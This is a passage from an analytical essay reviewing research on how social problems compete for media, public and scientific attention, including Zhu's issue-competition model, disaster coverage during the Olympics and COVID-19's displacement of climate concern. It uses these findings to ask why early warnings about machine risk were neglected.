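Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* examined this possibility for blogs, which grew in number from about 50 in 1999 to between 2.4 and 4.1 million in 2004. Maratea agreed that blogs offered far more room for claims about problems and gave outsiders a better chance to make them. But readers had no more time than before. Nearly 90 percent of blogs received fewer than 100 visits a day, while a handful received more than 100,000. Journalists and politicians watched that handful, and space on those blogs became another scarce resource to compete for.

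In September 2004 the CBS programme *60 Minutes II* broadcast memos that appeared to show George W. Bush receiving favourable treatment during his military service. Bloggers were questioning the memos' authenticity 19 minutes into the programme. According to Maratea, traditional journalists began to doubt the CBS report only after the supposed author's family expressed scepticism and document experts could not authenticate the memos. The bloggers could publish freely, but they still needed editors to believe them before their doubts reached most of the country.

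Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, tested more directly whether attention online is limited. In April 2014 the South Korean ferry *Sewol* sank and more than 300 people died. Koreans blamed both the government, for a failed rescue, and the ferry's owner, Byung-eun Yu. Jang and Park counted how often news articles, tweets and blog posts about the disaster mentioned each of them over the next 122 days. They checked whether the government got less attention on days when Yu got more, after allowing for the day of the week and longer trends.

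When attention to Yu rose by one standard deviation, attention to the government fell by 0.29 standard deviations in online news, 0.36 on Twitter and 0.25 on blogs, so the fall was about as large on social media as in the news. Since Twitter doesn't run out of space as a newspaper does, Jang and Park suggested that the limit lies in the minds of the audience.

That interpretation has some problems. Jang and Park found that earlier news coverage of Yu helped predict later tweets about him, so Twitter users may have been following newspapers that had limits of their own. Their graph also plots shares of the total coverage. If the calculations used shares too, an extra article about Yu would lower the government's share even if nobody dropped an article about the government. Yu and the government were also rival candidates for blame in the same story, so the result concerns competition between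 definitions of one problem more than competition between separate problems.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (2026) followed the same users of the social network Bluesky through an emerging geopolitical crisis. Some topics lost attention to the crisis, but others gained attention along with it, and part of the apparent shift came from a change in who was posting. *Measuring the impact of hits* (2026) studied online items so popular that they briefly attracted more attention than everything else combined. Other items lost attention roughly as fast as they would have through normal aging, and the disturbance lasted less than five minutes. This is evidence against strong competition online, at least over short periods. It is less informative about a foundation's budget or a scientist's career, where one choice can rule out another for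 years.

So Maratea's reply seems right but incomplete. Cheap publication removes one limit, but the audience has no more time than before. According to *Social Physics* (2026), a review of research on collective behaviour, the growing volume of content has shortened how long people stay engaged with any one item. Someone in Wiener's position could now publish every day without an editor's permission, but he would not be guaranteed readers, let alone colleagues.

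### What would count against the model

A defender can fit almost any outcome to the model afterwards, explaining a problem's success by its drama and a dramatic problem's failure by full arenas. To avoid this, researchers would have to rate a set of claims for drama, novelty and sponsorship before knowing what became of them. If dull claims without sponsors then did as well as dramatic ones with powerful sponsors, the model's account of selection would be wrong.

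Carrying capacity also has to be measured separately, because Hilgartner and Bosk predicted that one problem's rise brings another's decline only when capacity stays the same. If every problem gains coverage at once, a defender of the model can't legitimately reply that capacity must have grown without such a measurement.

A newspaper with a fixed number of pages may not have a fixed amount of space for social problems. When a crisis breaks, the editor can cut sport, fashion or features instead of coverage of other problems. If editors usually do this, the space for problems grows when there are more of them, so carrying capacity is not much of a limit and one problem need not displace another. Hilgartner and Bosk proposed studying political crises such as Watergate, which they expected to temporarily reduce the variety of other problems in the news.

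The choice of measure can decide the result of such a test. Camargo, John and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda*, proposed counting the "effective number of issues", which is 2 raised to the power *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* and *p* is each issue's share of attention. Five issues with equal shares give exactly 5. If each of the five fills 20 column inches and a crisis then takes 100 inches from the sports pages, the crisis has half the total and the others have a tenth each, so the effective number falls to about 4.5. The agenda has become less diverse, although the original five issues have kept all their space. A test of displacement therefore has to measure the amount of space each issue gets as well as its share.

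Polls that ask each person to name the single most important problem have the same difficulty, since the shares always add up to 100 percent. Camargo and colleagues noted earlier research showing that Americans' answers became more diverse between the 1950s and the 1990s. People spread their answers more evenly across issues, but this does not establish that they had more attention to give.

The most useful evidence on machine risk would come from editors who were short of material or funders who had money left over. If they still neglected machine risk, then competition did not cause the neglect in those cases. Good's 1970 article is a small example. The new journal that printed it presumably had pages to fill, but Good did not get the association he wanted.

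## Competition between issues in polls and news coverage

Hilgartner and Bosk predicted that when one problem gains attention, others tend to lose it, and later researchers have tested this. Most of them measure public attention with Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. They measure media attention by counting news stories or minutes of airtime.

This work grew out of research on agenda-setting, the influence of the news on which issues people consider important. McCombs reported in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that rankings of issues by news coverage and by public concern usually correlate at 0.5 or higher. For the 1960s, coverage in American news magazines and answers to Gallup's question correlated at 0.78. So in the decade when Wiener and Good gave their main warnings, the issues that most concerned the public were largely those with the most coverage.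 These correlations don't show that issues displace one another in people's minds, because an issue can only move up a ranking if another moves down.

### Zhu's model

By the early 1990s, many researchers were following a single issue over time to see whether more people named it after the news covered it. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) objected that this method treats each issue as if no others existed. In a preliminary test that included competing issues, he found that the single-issue method had overestimated the effect of coverage by 30 to 78 percent.

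Like Hilgartner and Bosk, Zhu thought that the media and the public have limited room for issues. He concluded that attention is a zero-sum game, in which an issue can gain attention only if others lose it. Even when surveys let people name as many issues as they like, the average person names no more than four or five.

In his model, news about an issue recruits people who were concerned about something else, and news about other issues draws people away from it. The change in concern about an issue from one week to the next is:

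Δ*P* = *b* Σ(*M* × *Q*) − *c* Σ(*N* × *P*)

*P* is the share of the public concerned about the issue, *M* is the number of stories about it, *Q* is the share concerned about a rival issue, and *N* is the number of stories about that rival. The sums run over all the rivals, and everything on the right-hand side comes from the week before. Concern about an issue changes by *b* times its coverage times concern about its rivals, minus *c* times the rivals' coverage times concern about the issue itself. The constants *b* and *c* measure how strongly coverage recruits people to the issue and to its rivals, respectively. Coverage is multiplied by concern because a story about the issue can only win over people who are not yet concerned about it, and a story about a rival can only draw away people who are.

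Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, the three problems Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991. He measured public concern with 16 polls, and news coverage by counting stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on the evening news of the three main networks over 48 weeks.

The deficit and the war drew people's attention from each other about equally strongly (coefficients of 0.53 and 0.47), but at different times. News about the deficit drew attention from the war around the federal government shutdown in October 1990. News about the war drew attention from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and again when the military build-up made war look imminent.

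News about the deficit or the war, however, increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters often speculated about how either would affect the economy. News about the recession seemed to reduce concern about the other two issues, but the effect was not statistically significant. Coverage of one issue can therefore increase concern about another if reporters connect the two.

Zhu concluded that competition was the norm because four of the six relationships he examined went in the direction he had predicted, but the two that weren't significant were among those four. He acknowledged that his three issues accounted for only 40 percent of the answers people gave, and that the calculation assumed people moved only among those three. He also had only 16 polls from which to produce 48 weekly figures, and he filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between polls. About two thirds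 of the weekly figures therefore contain no new information about public opinion, and the results look more precise than they are.

### An obscure issue in the model

An invented example shows what the model implies for an issue that hardly anyone has heard of. Suppose *b* equals *c*, the issue gets 2 stories a week, and its rivals together get 60. Let the shares of concern add up to 1, so that the rivals hold 1 − *P*. Concern stops changing when the issue gains as many people as it loses:

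2 × (1 − *P*) = 60 × *P*

This gives *P* = 2/62, or about 3 percent of public concern. The value of *b* cancels out and only affects how quickly concern reaches that level. If *b* is 0.005, an issue that starts at zero gains 1 percentage point in the first week and about 0.7 in the second, and it nearly reaches its final level after two months.

Changing the amount of coverage gives the following results:

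| Stories a week about the issue | Stories a week about its rivals | Share of concern it settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 120 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 30 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 6.3% |
| 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 0 | 30 | 0 |

If coverage of rival issues doubles while editors keep running the same two stories about an issue, public concern about that issue falls by half. This crowding out happens entirely among the public.

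Competition from other issues has a fairly weak effect on an obscure issue, however. Two extra stories a week about the issue raise concern as much as removing 30 stories about its rivals. In this model, winning over one or two editors in 1965 would have done as much to get the public thinking about machine risk as removing half of the other news.

With no stories, the issue attracts nobody, so if its share of the public starts at zero it stays there, whether rival issues get 120 stories, 30 or none. This also holds when *b* and *c* differ, because the share then settles at *bM*/(*bM* + *cN*), which is zero when *M* is zero. Competition for the public's concern therefore cannot explain why nobody is concerned about an issue with no coverage. If competition did exclude such an issue, it must have done so when editors decided what to cover, or earlier.

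Zhu described the public agenda as a series of filters, in which interest groups raise issues, the media select some of them, and the public and policymakers have room for fewer still. No interest group was raising machine risk, so it may well have been filtered out before the media chose which issues to cover.

Machine risk got some coverage because magazines interviewed Wiener. If it got 2 stories a year rather than 2 a week, while competing issues still got 60 a week, its share of public concern would settle at 0.06 percent, or about one person in a poll of 1,500. If the competing issues lost half their coverage, that number would rise to about two people.

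Even these figures may be too high, because the model uses the same *b* for every story about an issue, whether or not readers care. People respond to coverage mainly when they think the topic is relevant to them and feel unsure about it. McCombs reported a correlation of 0.55 between the issues on television news and the issues people considered important among those with a lot of this interest, but only 0.05 among those with little. Heavy coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky did not change most Americans' view of how well he was governing, because they thought the affair was irrelevant to that. Similarly, a reader could have enjoyed an article about Wiener's thinking machines but decided that the machines had nothing to do with his own life.

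The model also leaves out everything people learn from sources other than the news. Personal experience is an important omission for inflation and crime. Nobody had personal experience of machine risk, but many people had seen films about it, and the model does not account for any concern those films may have caused.

### Long-run evidence from Gallup's question

In *Capacity, Diversity, and Volatility of the Public Agenda* (1995), McCombs and Zhu used four decades of answers to Gallup's question to examine how many issues public attention can hold and whether that number changes. According to Camargo and colleagues, they also measured the diversity of the answers and their volatility, or how fast issues come and go.

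McCombs and Zhu found that Americans' answers had become more diverse and that volatility had increased. Jill Edy and Patrick Meirick later updated the work and also found greater diversity, but little change in volatility. They also criticised how McCombs and Zhu had measured volatility. The method came from medicine, where researchers use it to estimate how long patients survive after a diagnosis, but issues can return after they disappear.

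The increase in diversity fits poorly with the crowding-out explanation. If one or two very large issues had kept smaller ones out, it should have become easier for machine risk to get attention as people's answers spread across more issues. Yet it had no research organisation until 2000. A defender could reply that machine risk ranked too low to benefit, but then the large issues did not keep it out.

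In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) studied the relationships between issues in Gallup's polls from 1958 to 2020. Two issues compete if concern about one tends to fall as concern about the other rises, and cooperate if they rise and fall together. They coexist if neither affects the other. Peng and Zhu found that competition was the main pattern, and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed in six decades.

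Some of this competition could arise just because the shares have to add up to 100 percent. If there are *n* possible answers and support for each fluctuates by the same amount, the average correlation between pairs of answers must be −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.5 for three answers and about −0.11 for ten. The polls would therefore show some competition even if people never stopped caring about one problem when they began to care about another. Someone who said "the deficit" in July and "the war" in August may still have been just as concerned about the deficit.

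Peng and Zhu found that issues involving materialist values (physical safety and economic security) were more likely to compete with one another, while those involving postmaterialist values (such as rights, self-expression and the quality of life) were more likely to cooperate. This difference is harder to explain by the arithmetic, because the arithmetic applies to all the answers.

War and unemployment are clearly materialist issues. Machine risk would probably have competed with them if people had seen it as a threat to their lives or livelihoods. But people who saw it that way could easily have treated it as part of the danger of war or the loss of jobs, and pollsters would then have recorded their answer as "war" or "unemployment". We could not tell from the polls alone whether machine risk had been absorbed into these issues or displaced by them.

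### Issues that rise together

News coverage provides a better test in one respect, because researchers can count the stories about each issue separately and the counts do not have to add up to a fixed total. James Hertog, John Finnegan and Emily Kahn used such counts to test Hilgartner and Bosk's model on AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in work presented in 1992 and published in 1994. According to Zhu, they found that coverage of these diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing, even though an editor might think that one disease story a day is enough.

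Environmental news shows a similar pattern over a much longer period. In *When attention drives attention*, Djerf-Pierre (2012) examined all the environmental stories on the main news programme of Swedish public television from 1961 to 2010. When coverage of one kind of environmental problem increased, coverage of the other kinds increased too, and she concluded that a surge of interest in one problem generates attention to others.

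Such a correlation could also have a common cause. For example, an event like the 1972 United Nations conference on the environment in Stockholm could increase coverage of many environmental problems at once, without coverage of one problem increasing coverage of the others. In either case, the problems did not compete for a fixed amount of environmental news.

Djerf-Pierre's other 2012 study, *The crowding-out effect*, covered 30 years of television news and compared the environment with unrelated topics. According to *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change* (2021), an article about the Swiss media during the pandemic, she found that news about the economy and war crowds out environmental news in times of crisis. Hans-Bernd Brosius and Hans Mathias Kepplinger, who studied German television, called issues that take coverage from others "killer issues" and those that lose it "victim issues".

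British television may provide another example. The Conversation's *Cycle of silence* describes how Richard Thomas compared the ten o'clock weekday news on the BBC and ITV in 2007 and 2014. By 2014, coverage of the economy had increased significantly and environmental issues had almost disappeared. The financial crisis began between those years, so displacement is a reasonable explanation. But comparing only two years cannot rule out Downs's alternative, that people had lost interest in the environment after a period of excitement.

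These findings are consistent if coverage of one topic increases coverage of related topics but takes space from unrelated ones. A newspaper that hires an environment reporter to write about oil spills will probably also publish that reporter's stories about pesticides, while coverage of a war leaves less space for both.

If so, the issues said to have crowded out machine risk should have affected attention to it in different ways. During a crisis, nuclear war could take space from almost any other subject. Automation was closely related to machine risk, and reporters who wrote about computers replacing clerks were among the few likely to telephone Wiener. Coverage of automation may therefore have increased coverage of machine risk, at least if reporters and readers noticed that Wiener was also warning about more than job losses.

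### Disasters and the Olympic Games

In all these studies, one issue could lose attention while another gains it for reasons other than competition. Coverage of pollution might fall during a war because the war takes up the space, or because the air was cleaner that year. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, avoided this ambiguity by studying events that fill the news but don't affect the issue that loses coverage.

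"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examines 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. American television networks covered about 10 percent of them on the evening news, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 percent. The Olympic Games don't affect how serious a flood in Bangladesh is, so if floods during the Games get less coverage than similar floods at other times, the most likely reason is that the Games took up the airtime.

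On average, a disaster during the Games was 5 percentage points less likely to get on the news, about half the usual chance, and 6 points less likely to receive relief. It had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day.

Eisensee and Strömberg also measured how busy the news was overall by counting the minutes that broadcasts spent on their top three segments. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, the average was 16.5 minutes, and NBC reported nothing else. A disaster at the busiest time had to kill about six times as many people as one at the quietest time to have the same chance of receiving relief.

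They illustrated the effect with two storms in India. In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine shootings. The networks covered the school shooting and ignored the storm, and the victims got no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, a storm had killed 250 people when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released US aid.

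Officials also follow the Olympics and murder trials, and this distraction, rather than the lack of coverage, could have reduced the relief. To check this, Eisensee and Strömberg repeated the analysis without the four summer Games that had caused political disputes, and the effect of the Games on relief was just as strong. They also left out the busiest third of each year, when news such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 could have kept officials occupied. The estimated effect of news pressure on relief did not shrink, though with fewer disasters to compare it was no longer statistically significant. The distinction between distraction and lack of coverage matters less for the question of crowding out than for their study, because the Games have still displaced a flood if an official neglects it to watch them himself.

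The effect of news coverage on disaster relief is much less certain than the effect of the Olympics on coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a news story raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening, with a standard error of about 25 points. Their estimate using the Olympics alone was 110 points, which is impossible for a change in probability and shows how rough these figures are. They thought the average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points.

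Competition mattered mainly in borderline cases, as it does when a committee chooses subjects for its hearings. Very large disasters get coverage and relief whatever else is happening, very small ones usually get neither, and those in between do better in a week with little other news.

The kind of disaster also affected coverage more than its timing did. The networks covered around 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5 percent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages, although droughts killed far more people on average than earthquakes did. That gap is about 25 percentage points, while the Olympics made a difference of only 5.

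Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development, explained that wars and famines develop slowly and give reporters fewer spectacular events than earthquakes do. The disaster data therefore suggest that competition removes some stories from the news, but that a danger as slow as machine risk would probably have gone unreported even in a quiet week.

A result from Eisensee and Strömberg also agrees with Djerf-Pierre's. The networks were about 7 percent more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Eisensee and Strömberg had expected that covering one disaster might make the media less interested in the next. A warning about thinking machines might similarly have benefited from an earlier story about a computer that had gone wrong.

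### Issues that never reach the count

Most of these studies can only examine issues that already have some attention. Zhu chose the three problems that people named most often. Peng and Zhu needed problems that enough people had mentioned to Gallup, and Djerf-Pierre needed stories that had been on television. Part of the reason is that researchers test for competition by checking whether attention to one issue falls when attention to another rises, and attention that is zero every month never falls.

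Another reason is practical. Researchers can look up which issues people named, but they have no list of all the issues people could have named and didn't. In a poll of 1,500 people, a single answer about thinking machines would probably end up under "other".

Eisensee and Strömberg came closest to solving this, because their data included disasters that never got on the evening news, about nine in ten of the total. A research centre in Belgium made this possible by recording disasters whether or not the American networks cover them. An event qualifies if, for instance, it kills at least 10 people or affects at least 100. But foreign disasters are an established category of news. Editors know what an earthquake story looks like, and the US government has an office that responds to earthquakes, while machine risk had no equivalent of either.

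In principle, someone could build a similar database of scientific warnings. They could collect every article in *Science* and a few comparable journals between 1950 and 1990 that warned of a future danger, record which ones newspapers reported, and check whether warnings were reported less often in weeks with more competing news. The database would include Wiener's article, which appeared in May 1960, the month the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. News of the incident may have drawn readers away from the article, but a single case cannot show whether it did. The test would need hundreds of warnings, and it would measure only how timing affected newspaper coverage over a few weeks, not why so few people worked on machine risk for the next forty years.

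National totals can also hide attention within small groups. Cavari and Freedman compared public priorities in the United States and Israel and found that people's social and demographic backgrounds explain some of the changes. If a few thousand engineers in 1965 had been seriously interested in machine risk, Gallup's figures would not have shown it.

Gallup's question is particularly poor at measuring concern about distant dangers because it asks about the country's most important problem now. Someone who had read Wiener in 1960, agreed with him, and expected dangerous machines in forty years could reasonably have named the Soviet Union instead. *Projecting Tomorrow's Challenges* (2025) separates the problems people consider most urgent from those they consider most important for the future, using surveys from the French presidential election of 2022 and from Israel during the war in Gaza.

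## What COVID-19 displaced in public worry, public attention and science

The COVID-19 pandemic comes closer to an experiment on attention than ordinary polls and news counts do. It came to dominate the news within a few weeks in early 2020, for reasons unrelated to how fast the climate was warming or how many people had diabetes. If attention to those older problems suddenly fell then, the pandemic is the likely cause.

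COVID-19 is a messier test of competition for attention than the Olympic Games, which reduce coverage of floods only by taking up airtime. Lockdowns also closed laboratories and kept climate protesters off the streets, which would have reduced attention to other problems even if newspapers had unlimited space and people could think about any number of problems at once.

### Weber's finite pool of worry

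In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so that as they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. She called this the finite pool of worry and used it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. After the recession of 2008, Weber and the psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh each reported that economic trouble had made people less concerned about climate change. Whitmarsh reported that people expressed this as doubt about whether the problem was real or severe.

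A similar hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, is that people who give more attention to one threat give less to others, whether or not their worry changes. Other issues could therefore have drawn attention away from machine risk even if Weber was wrong about worry.

### Surveys before and during the pandemic

For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 people in April 2019, chosen to resemble the population of the United Kingdom, about how serious climate change was and whether it was real. In June 2020, after three months of lockdown, they asked the same people the same questions, and 1,858 answered.

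The answers had hardly changed. Three of the four questions about seriousness showed no significant change, and on the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Four of the five answers about whether climate change is real and caused by humans shifted very slightly towards more belief, the opposite of what Whitmarsh had found after 2008. When Evensen and colleagues asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19. When the question was about the United Kingdom alone, respondents chose the two about equally often.

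School strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires took place between the surveys and might have raised concern by as much as the virus lowered it, which would have hidden the virus's effect. Evensen and colleagues found no significant correlation between having heard of these events and a change in how severe people thought climate change was. However, the surveys asked people to judge seriousness, which is only a rough measure of how worried they feel, and the researchers could not correct for this.

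In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) asked people directly about their worry and combined these surveys with news and tweets from the United States, Italy and China. An earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As COVID-19 drew more worry and attention, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not.

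In the poster's data, worry even seemed to spread. People who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change, and worry about terrorism was higher when there were more COVID-19 cases. Some people saw the virus and climate change as related problems, but this did not fully explain the link. Psychologists call this spread of worry affect generalisation, where fear of one danger makes other dangers feel worse.

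Not every other problem lost attention. Tweets and news articles about the economy and unemployment increased along with those about COVID-19. Zhu found a similar pattern for the recession.

### What people posted online

Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets with a location in the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" fell by 56 percent, from 0.145 percent between March 2019 and February 2020 to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. Such tweets were less common in every month of the later period than in any month of the earlier one.

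This fall is much too large for the pandemic to have displaced every other topic in equal proportion. The word "covid" appeared in about 1.5 percent of the tweets, which would have lowered climate's share only from 0.145 to 0.143 percent. Many people wrote about the pandemic without using that word, but even if it took up 15 percent of all tweets, climate's share would have fallen only to about 0.123 percent. Either climate change competed with the pandemic more directly than football or television did, or something besides competition was also lowering climate's share, such as the end of the street protests.

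Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analysed every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. The drop was steeper there, with sharing of links about climate change falling by 80 percent in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, so a dramatic event could still draw attention to climate change during the pandemic.

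Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, studied nearly 19 million tweets mentioning "climate change" from 2019 to 2021. The yearly total fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to the university's press release, *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022). It fell even though more people were using Twitter and there were more Atlantic hurricanes and larger wildfires. There were also fewer climate tweets on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths.

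Traditional media covered climate change more in 2021, but people still tweeted about it less. Smirnov and Hsieh concluded that a lack of coverage had not caused the decline. That points to a limit on the audience's attention, as Jang and Park had suggested.

Smirnov and Hsieh also found that when COVID-19 numbers rose, the remaining climate tweets contained less fear, anger and negative language, which they took as support for a finite pool of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) repeated the analysis on nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022. It used three word lists to score emotion and controlled for media coverage, climate disasters and political events such as the 2020 presidential election. Expressions of fear and anxiety again declined during surges of the virus. The association was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of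 the next two years.

### Steady worry in surveys, less fear in tweets

Survey researchers ask everyone in their sample about climate change, including people who have not thought about it for months, whereas people who tweet about it have chosen to do so that day. The Harris polls on pollution in the 1970s had a similar split between prompted and unprompted answers.

This explains why surveys and tweets differ on attention, but not why the remaining climate tweets became calmer. The mix of tweets may have changed. Suppose that people ordinarily post 1,000 tweets about climate change a week, of which 400 are fearful and 600 are dry comments on policy or science. If a pandemic leads half of the fearful tweeters to write about the virus instead, 200 fearful tweets and 600 dry ones remain. The fearful share drops from 40 to 25 percent, though nobody has become less worried about the climate.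 Controlling for hurricanes and elections does not correct for this. A similar change in mix explained part of the apparent shift in attention on Bluesky.

The scoring is also crude. VADER, one of the three tools, counts emotional words, weights them, and adjusts for features such as exclamation marks and negations, according to the World Happiness Report (2022). It distinguishes only between positive and negative sentiment, and it would miss the fear of someone who posts a link to a temperature chart without comment.

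Surveys are biased in the other direction. Someone who has called climate change "very serious" for ten years can say so again without feeling worried, so their answer may stay the same even if they worry less often. Timing could also matter, because two surveys 14 months apart would miss a week-long dip in worry. This explains the results of Sisco and colleagues less well, since they surveyed people repeatedly.

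The surveys measure worry better than the tweets do if worry means a settled view of how bad and how likely a threat is, and they give little support to a finite pool. The tweets may still show that people have less room for fear on a particular day. Evensen and colleagues suggested another way to keep part of Weber's idea, which is that climate change had perhaps become a "permanent member" of many people's pool since 2008 and so was harder to push out. Wars may also have a different effect from epidemics. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress among young people, describes the evidence for the hypothesis as mixed but cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

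None of these researchers could control who became afraid of the virus. Survey experiments on AI risks can avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses who reads which warning.

### Attention to other diseases

Smith, Shiffman and colleagues (2021), in *The rise and fall of global health issues*, applied Hilgartner and Bosk's arenas model to the pandemic. They compared 2019 with 2020 for three health problems at different points in their careers: HIV/AIDS, which had been prominent for decades, diabetes, which had gained ground over about twenty years, and Alzheimer's disease, which had only recently begun to rise. They looked at foreign aid, the drug industry, scientific research, the news and civil society. Their counts for news and clinical trials give these changes:

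| | HIV/AIDS | Diabetes | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | +41% | +26% | −21% |
| Clinical trials with industry funding | +18% | 0 | +17% |
| Clinical trials without industry funding | −18% | −4% | −1% |

COVID-19 rose to or near the top in every arena, and in the news it got about 26 times as many articles as any of the three older diseases. Yet most of the figures for those diseases held steady or rose, and Smith and colleagues concluded that several arenas had expanded their agendas to make room. Foreign aid both expanded and was diverted. Of the roughly $12 billion that donor governments allocated to COVID-19 in developing countries, about $7 billion was new or extra-budgetary money and $5 billion was taken from other uses.

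The growth in news coverage may be overstated, because a database search also counts articles about the virus that mention diabetes, and many must have mentioned it because it made the infection more dangerous. Alzheimer's disease, the least established of the three, was the only one to lose coverage, which is consistent with newer issues being crowded out more easily. But in the trials without industry funding, the oldest issue lost the most and the newest lost almost nothing. Three diseases over two years are too few to settle whether newer issues suffer more.

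### How much other research disappeared

In 2020, scientists had strong reasons to set aside their other work for COVID-19, and journals had strong reasons to publish the results. Raynaud, Goutaudier and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on publication dynamics and non-COVID-19 research production*, counted original studies in ten leading medical journals. Projecting the 2019 trend forward, they estimated that nine of the journals would have published 1,632 studies on subjects other than COVID-19 between February and December 2020. Those nine published 1,344, which is 288 (18 percent) fewer.

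Six of the journals, including the *Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*, cut back on other subjects. Three, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, kept up their usual output and added COVID-19 studies. The tenth, *Clinical Infectious Diseases*, went from a median of 12 non-COVID studies a week to 28.5, a pattern so unusual that Raynaud and colleagues left the journal out of their projection. On those medians, it added more non-COVID studies than the other nine together lost. An author whose paper the *Lancet* had no room for might therefore have found space elsewhere, though perhaps not if the paper was outside infectious diseases.

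Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, covered far more ground, with 3.6 million biomedical papers from 2019 and 2020. They scored each of 28,318 subject headings by how often its papers in 2020 were also about COVID-19:

σ = (papers on the subject that are also about COVID-19) / (all papers on the subject)

Loss of taste, for example, scored 0.96. Output on the most closely related subjects grew about 6.5 times. Output on unrelated subjects fell by 10 to 12 percent, or by 16 to 19 percent when papers were weighted by journal impact. Clinical trial publications on unrelated subjects fell by 24 percent. Research on vaping, which had been growing quickly before the pandemic, slowed in 2020.

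Riccaboni and Verginer used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in unrelated subjects from the change in related ones. This cancels out anything that affected all subjects equally, so the method is good at isolating the boom in COVID-19 research. It is less helpful for measuring displacement, because the fall of 10 to 12 percent is the change in the unrelated subjects themselves, and there is no further group to compare them with. The fall therefore includes the effects of other disruptions in 2020, such as closed laboratories and hospitals that could not run trials. Journals also rushed COVID-19 papers into print, which may have delayed other papers without preventing them.

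The evidence on funding is a better sign of real displacement. Among the subjects closest to COVID-19, the number of papers listing a grant from before 2019 roughly tripled. Those grants predate the disease, so scientists were apparently spending money meant for other work.

Farji-Brener and Amador-Vargas (2023), in *Collateral damage*, tried to separate displacement from disruption by comparing publication rates in medicine and other sciences. If COVID-19 research was taking people and equipment from neighbouring fields, rates should have fallen most in medicine. Instead, they fell abruptly in all the areas examined, which suggests that general disruption caused much of the decline.

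It is not certain that publishing on subjects other than COVID-19 fell at all. Whitaker, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, examined more than 17 million papers from all fields. Only 3.7 percent of the English-language output of 2020 to 2022 was about COVID-19. The number of journal articles on other subjects rose from 3.64 million in 2019 to 3.90 million in 2020 and about 4.1 million in each of the next two years. Growth slowed, however, as monthly output had been rising by 7,260 articles a month in 2019 and afterwards rose by only 1,385 a month. But 2019 is a doubtful baseline, because growth at that rate would increase monthly output by nearly 30 percent in a year, which no literature keeps up for long. Whitaker and colleagues did find declines when they looked only at medical journals.

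### Projects that nobody started

Published papers mostly come from work that began earlier, so they are a poor guide to how much new work scientists are starting. In *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (2021), Gao, Yin and colleagues surveyed leaders of research groups in the United States and Europe about the projects they had started. The surveys, in April 2020 and January 2021, drew 6,982 responses in all. About a third of respondents had worked on COVID-19, and they reported almost no change in their output. The others reported 9 percent fewer publications in 2020 than in 2019, 15 percent fewer submissions and 36 percent fewer new projects. Scientists in the sample started about three projects in a normal year, so they lost roughly one each. The share of all respondents who started no new projects rose from about 9 percent to about 27 percent.

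New projects matter most for a topic that does not exist yet, because someone has to start the work before anyone can publish it. Gao and colleagues could not say what caused the drop in new projects. It was about the same size in nearly every field, including fields that need no laboratory, and it was larger for women and for parents of young children. New collaborations also declined. Cancelled meetings and closed schools could explain these patterns at least as well as competition between topics. Displacement may be clearest among the scientists who worked on COVID-19. If they started as many projects as usual and some were about the virus, they must have started fewer on other subjects.

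### The cost of changing subject

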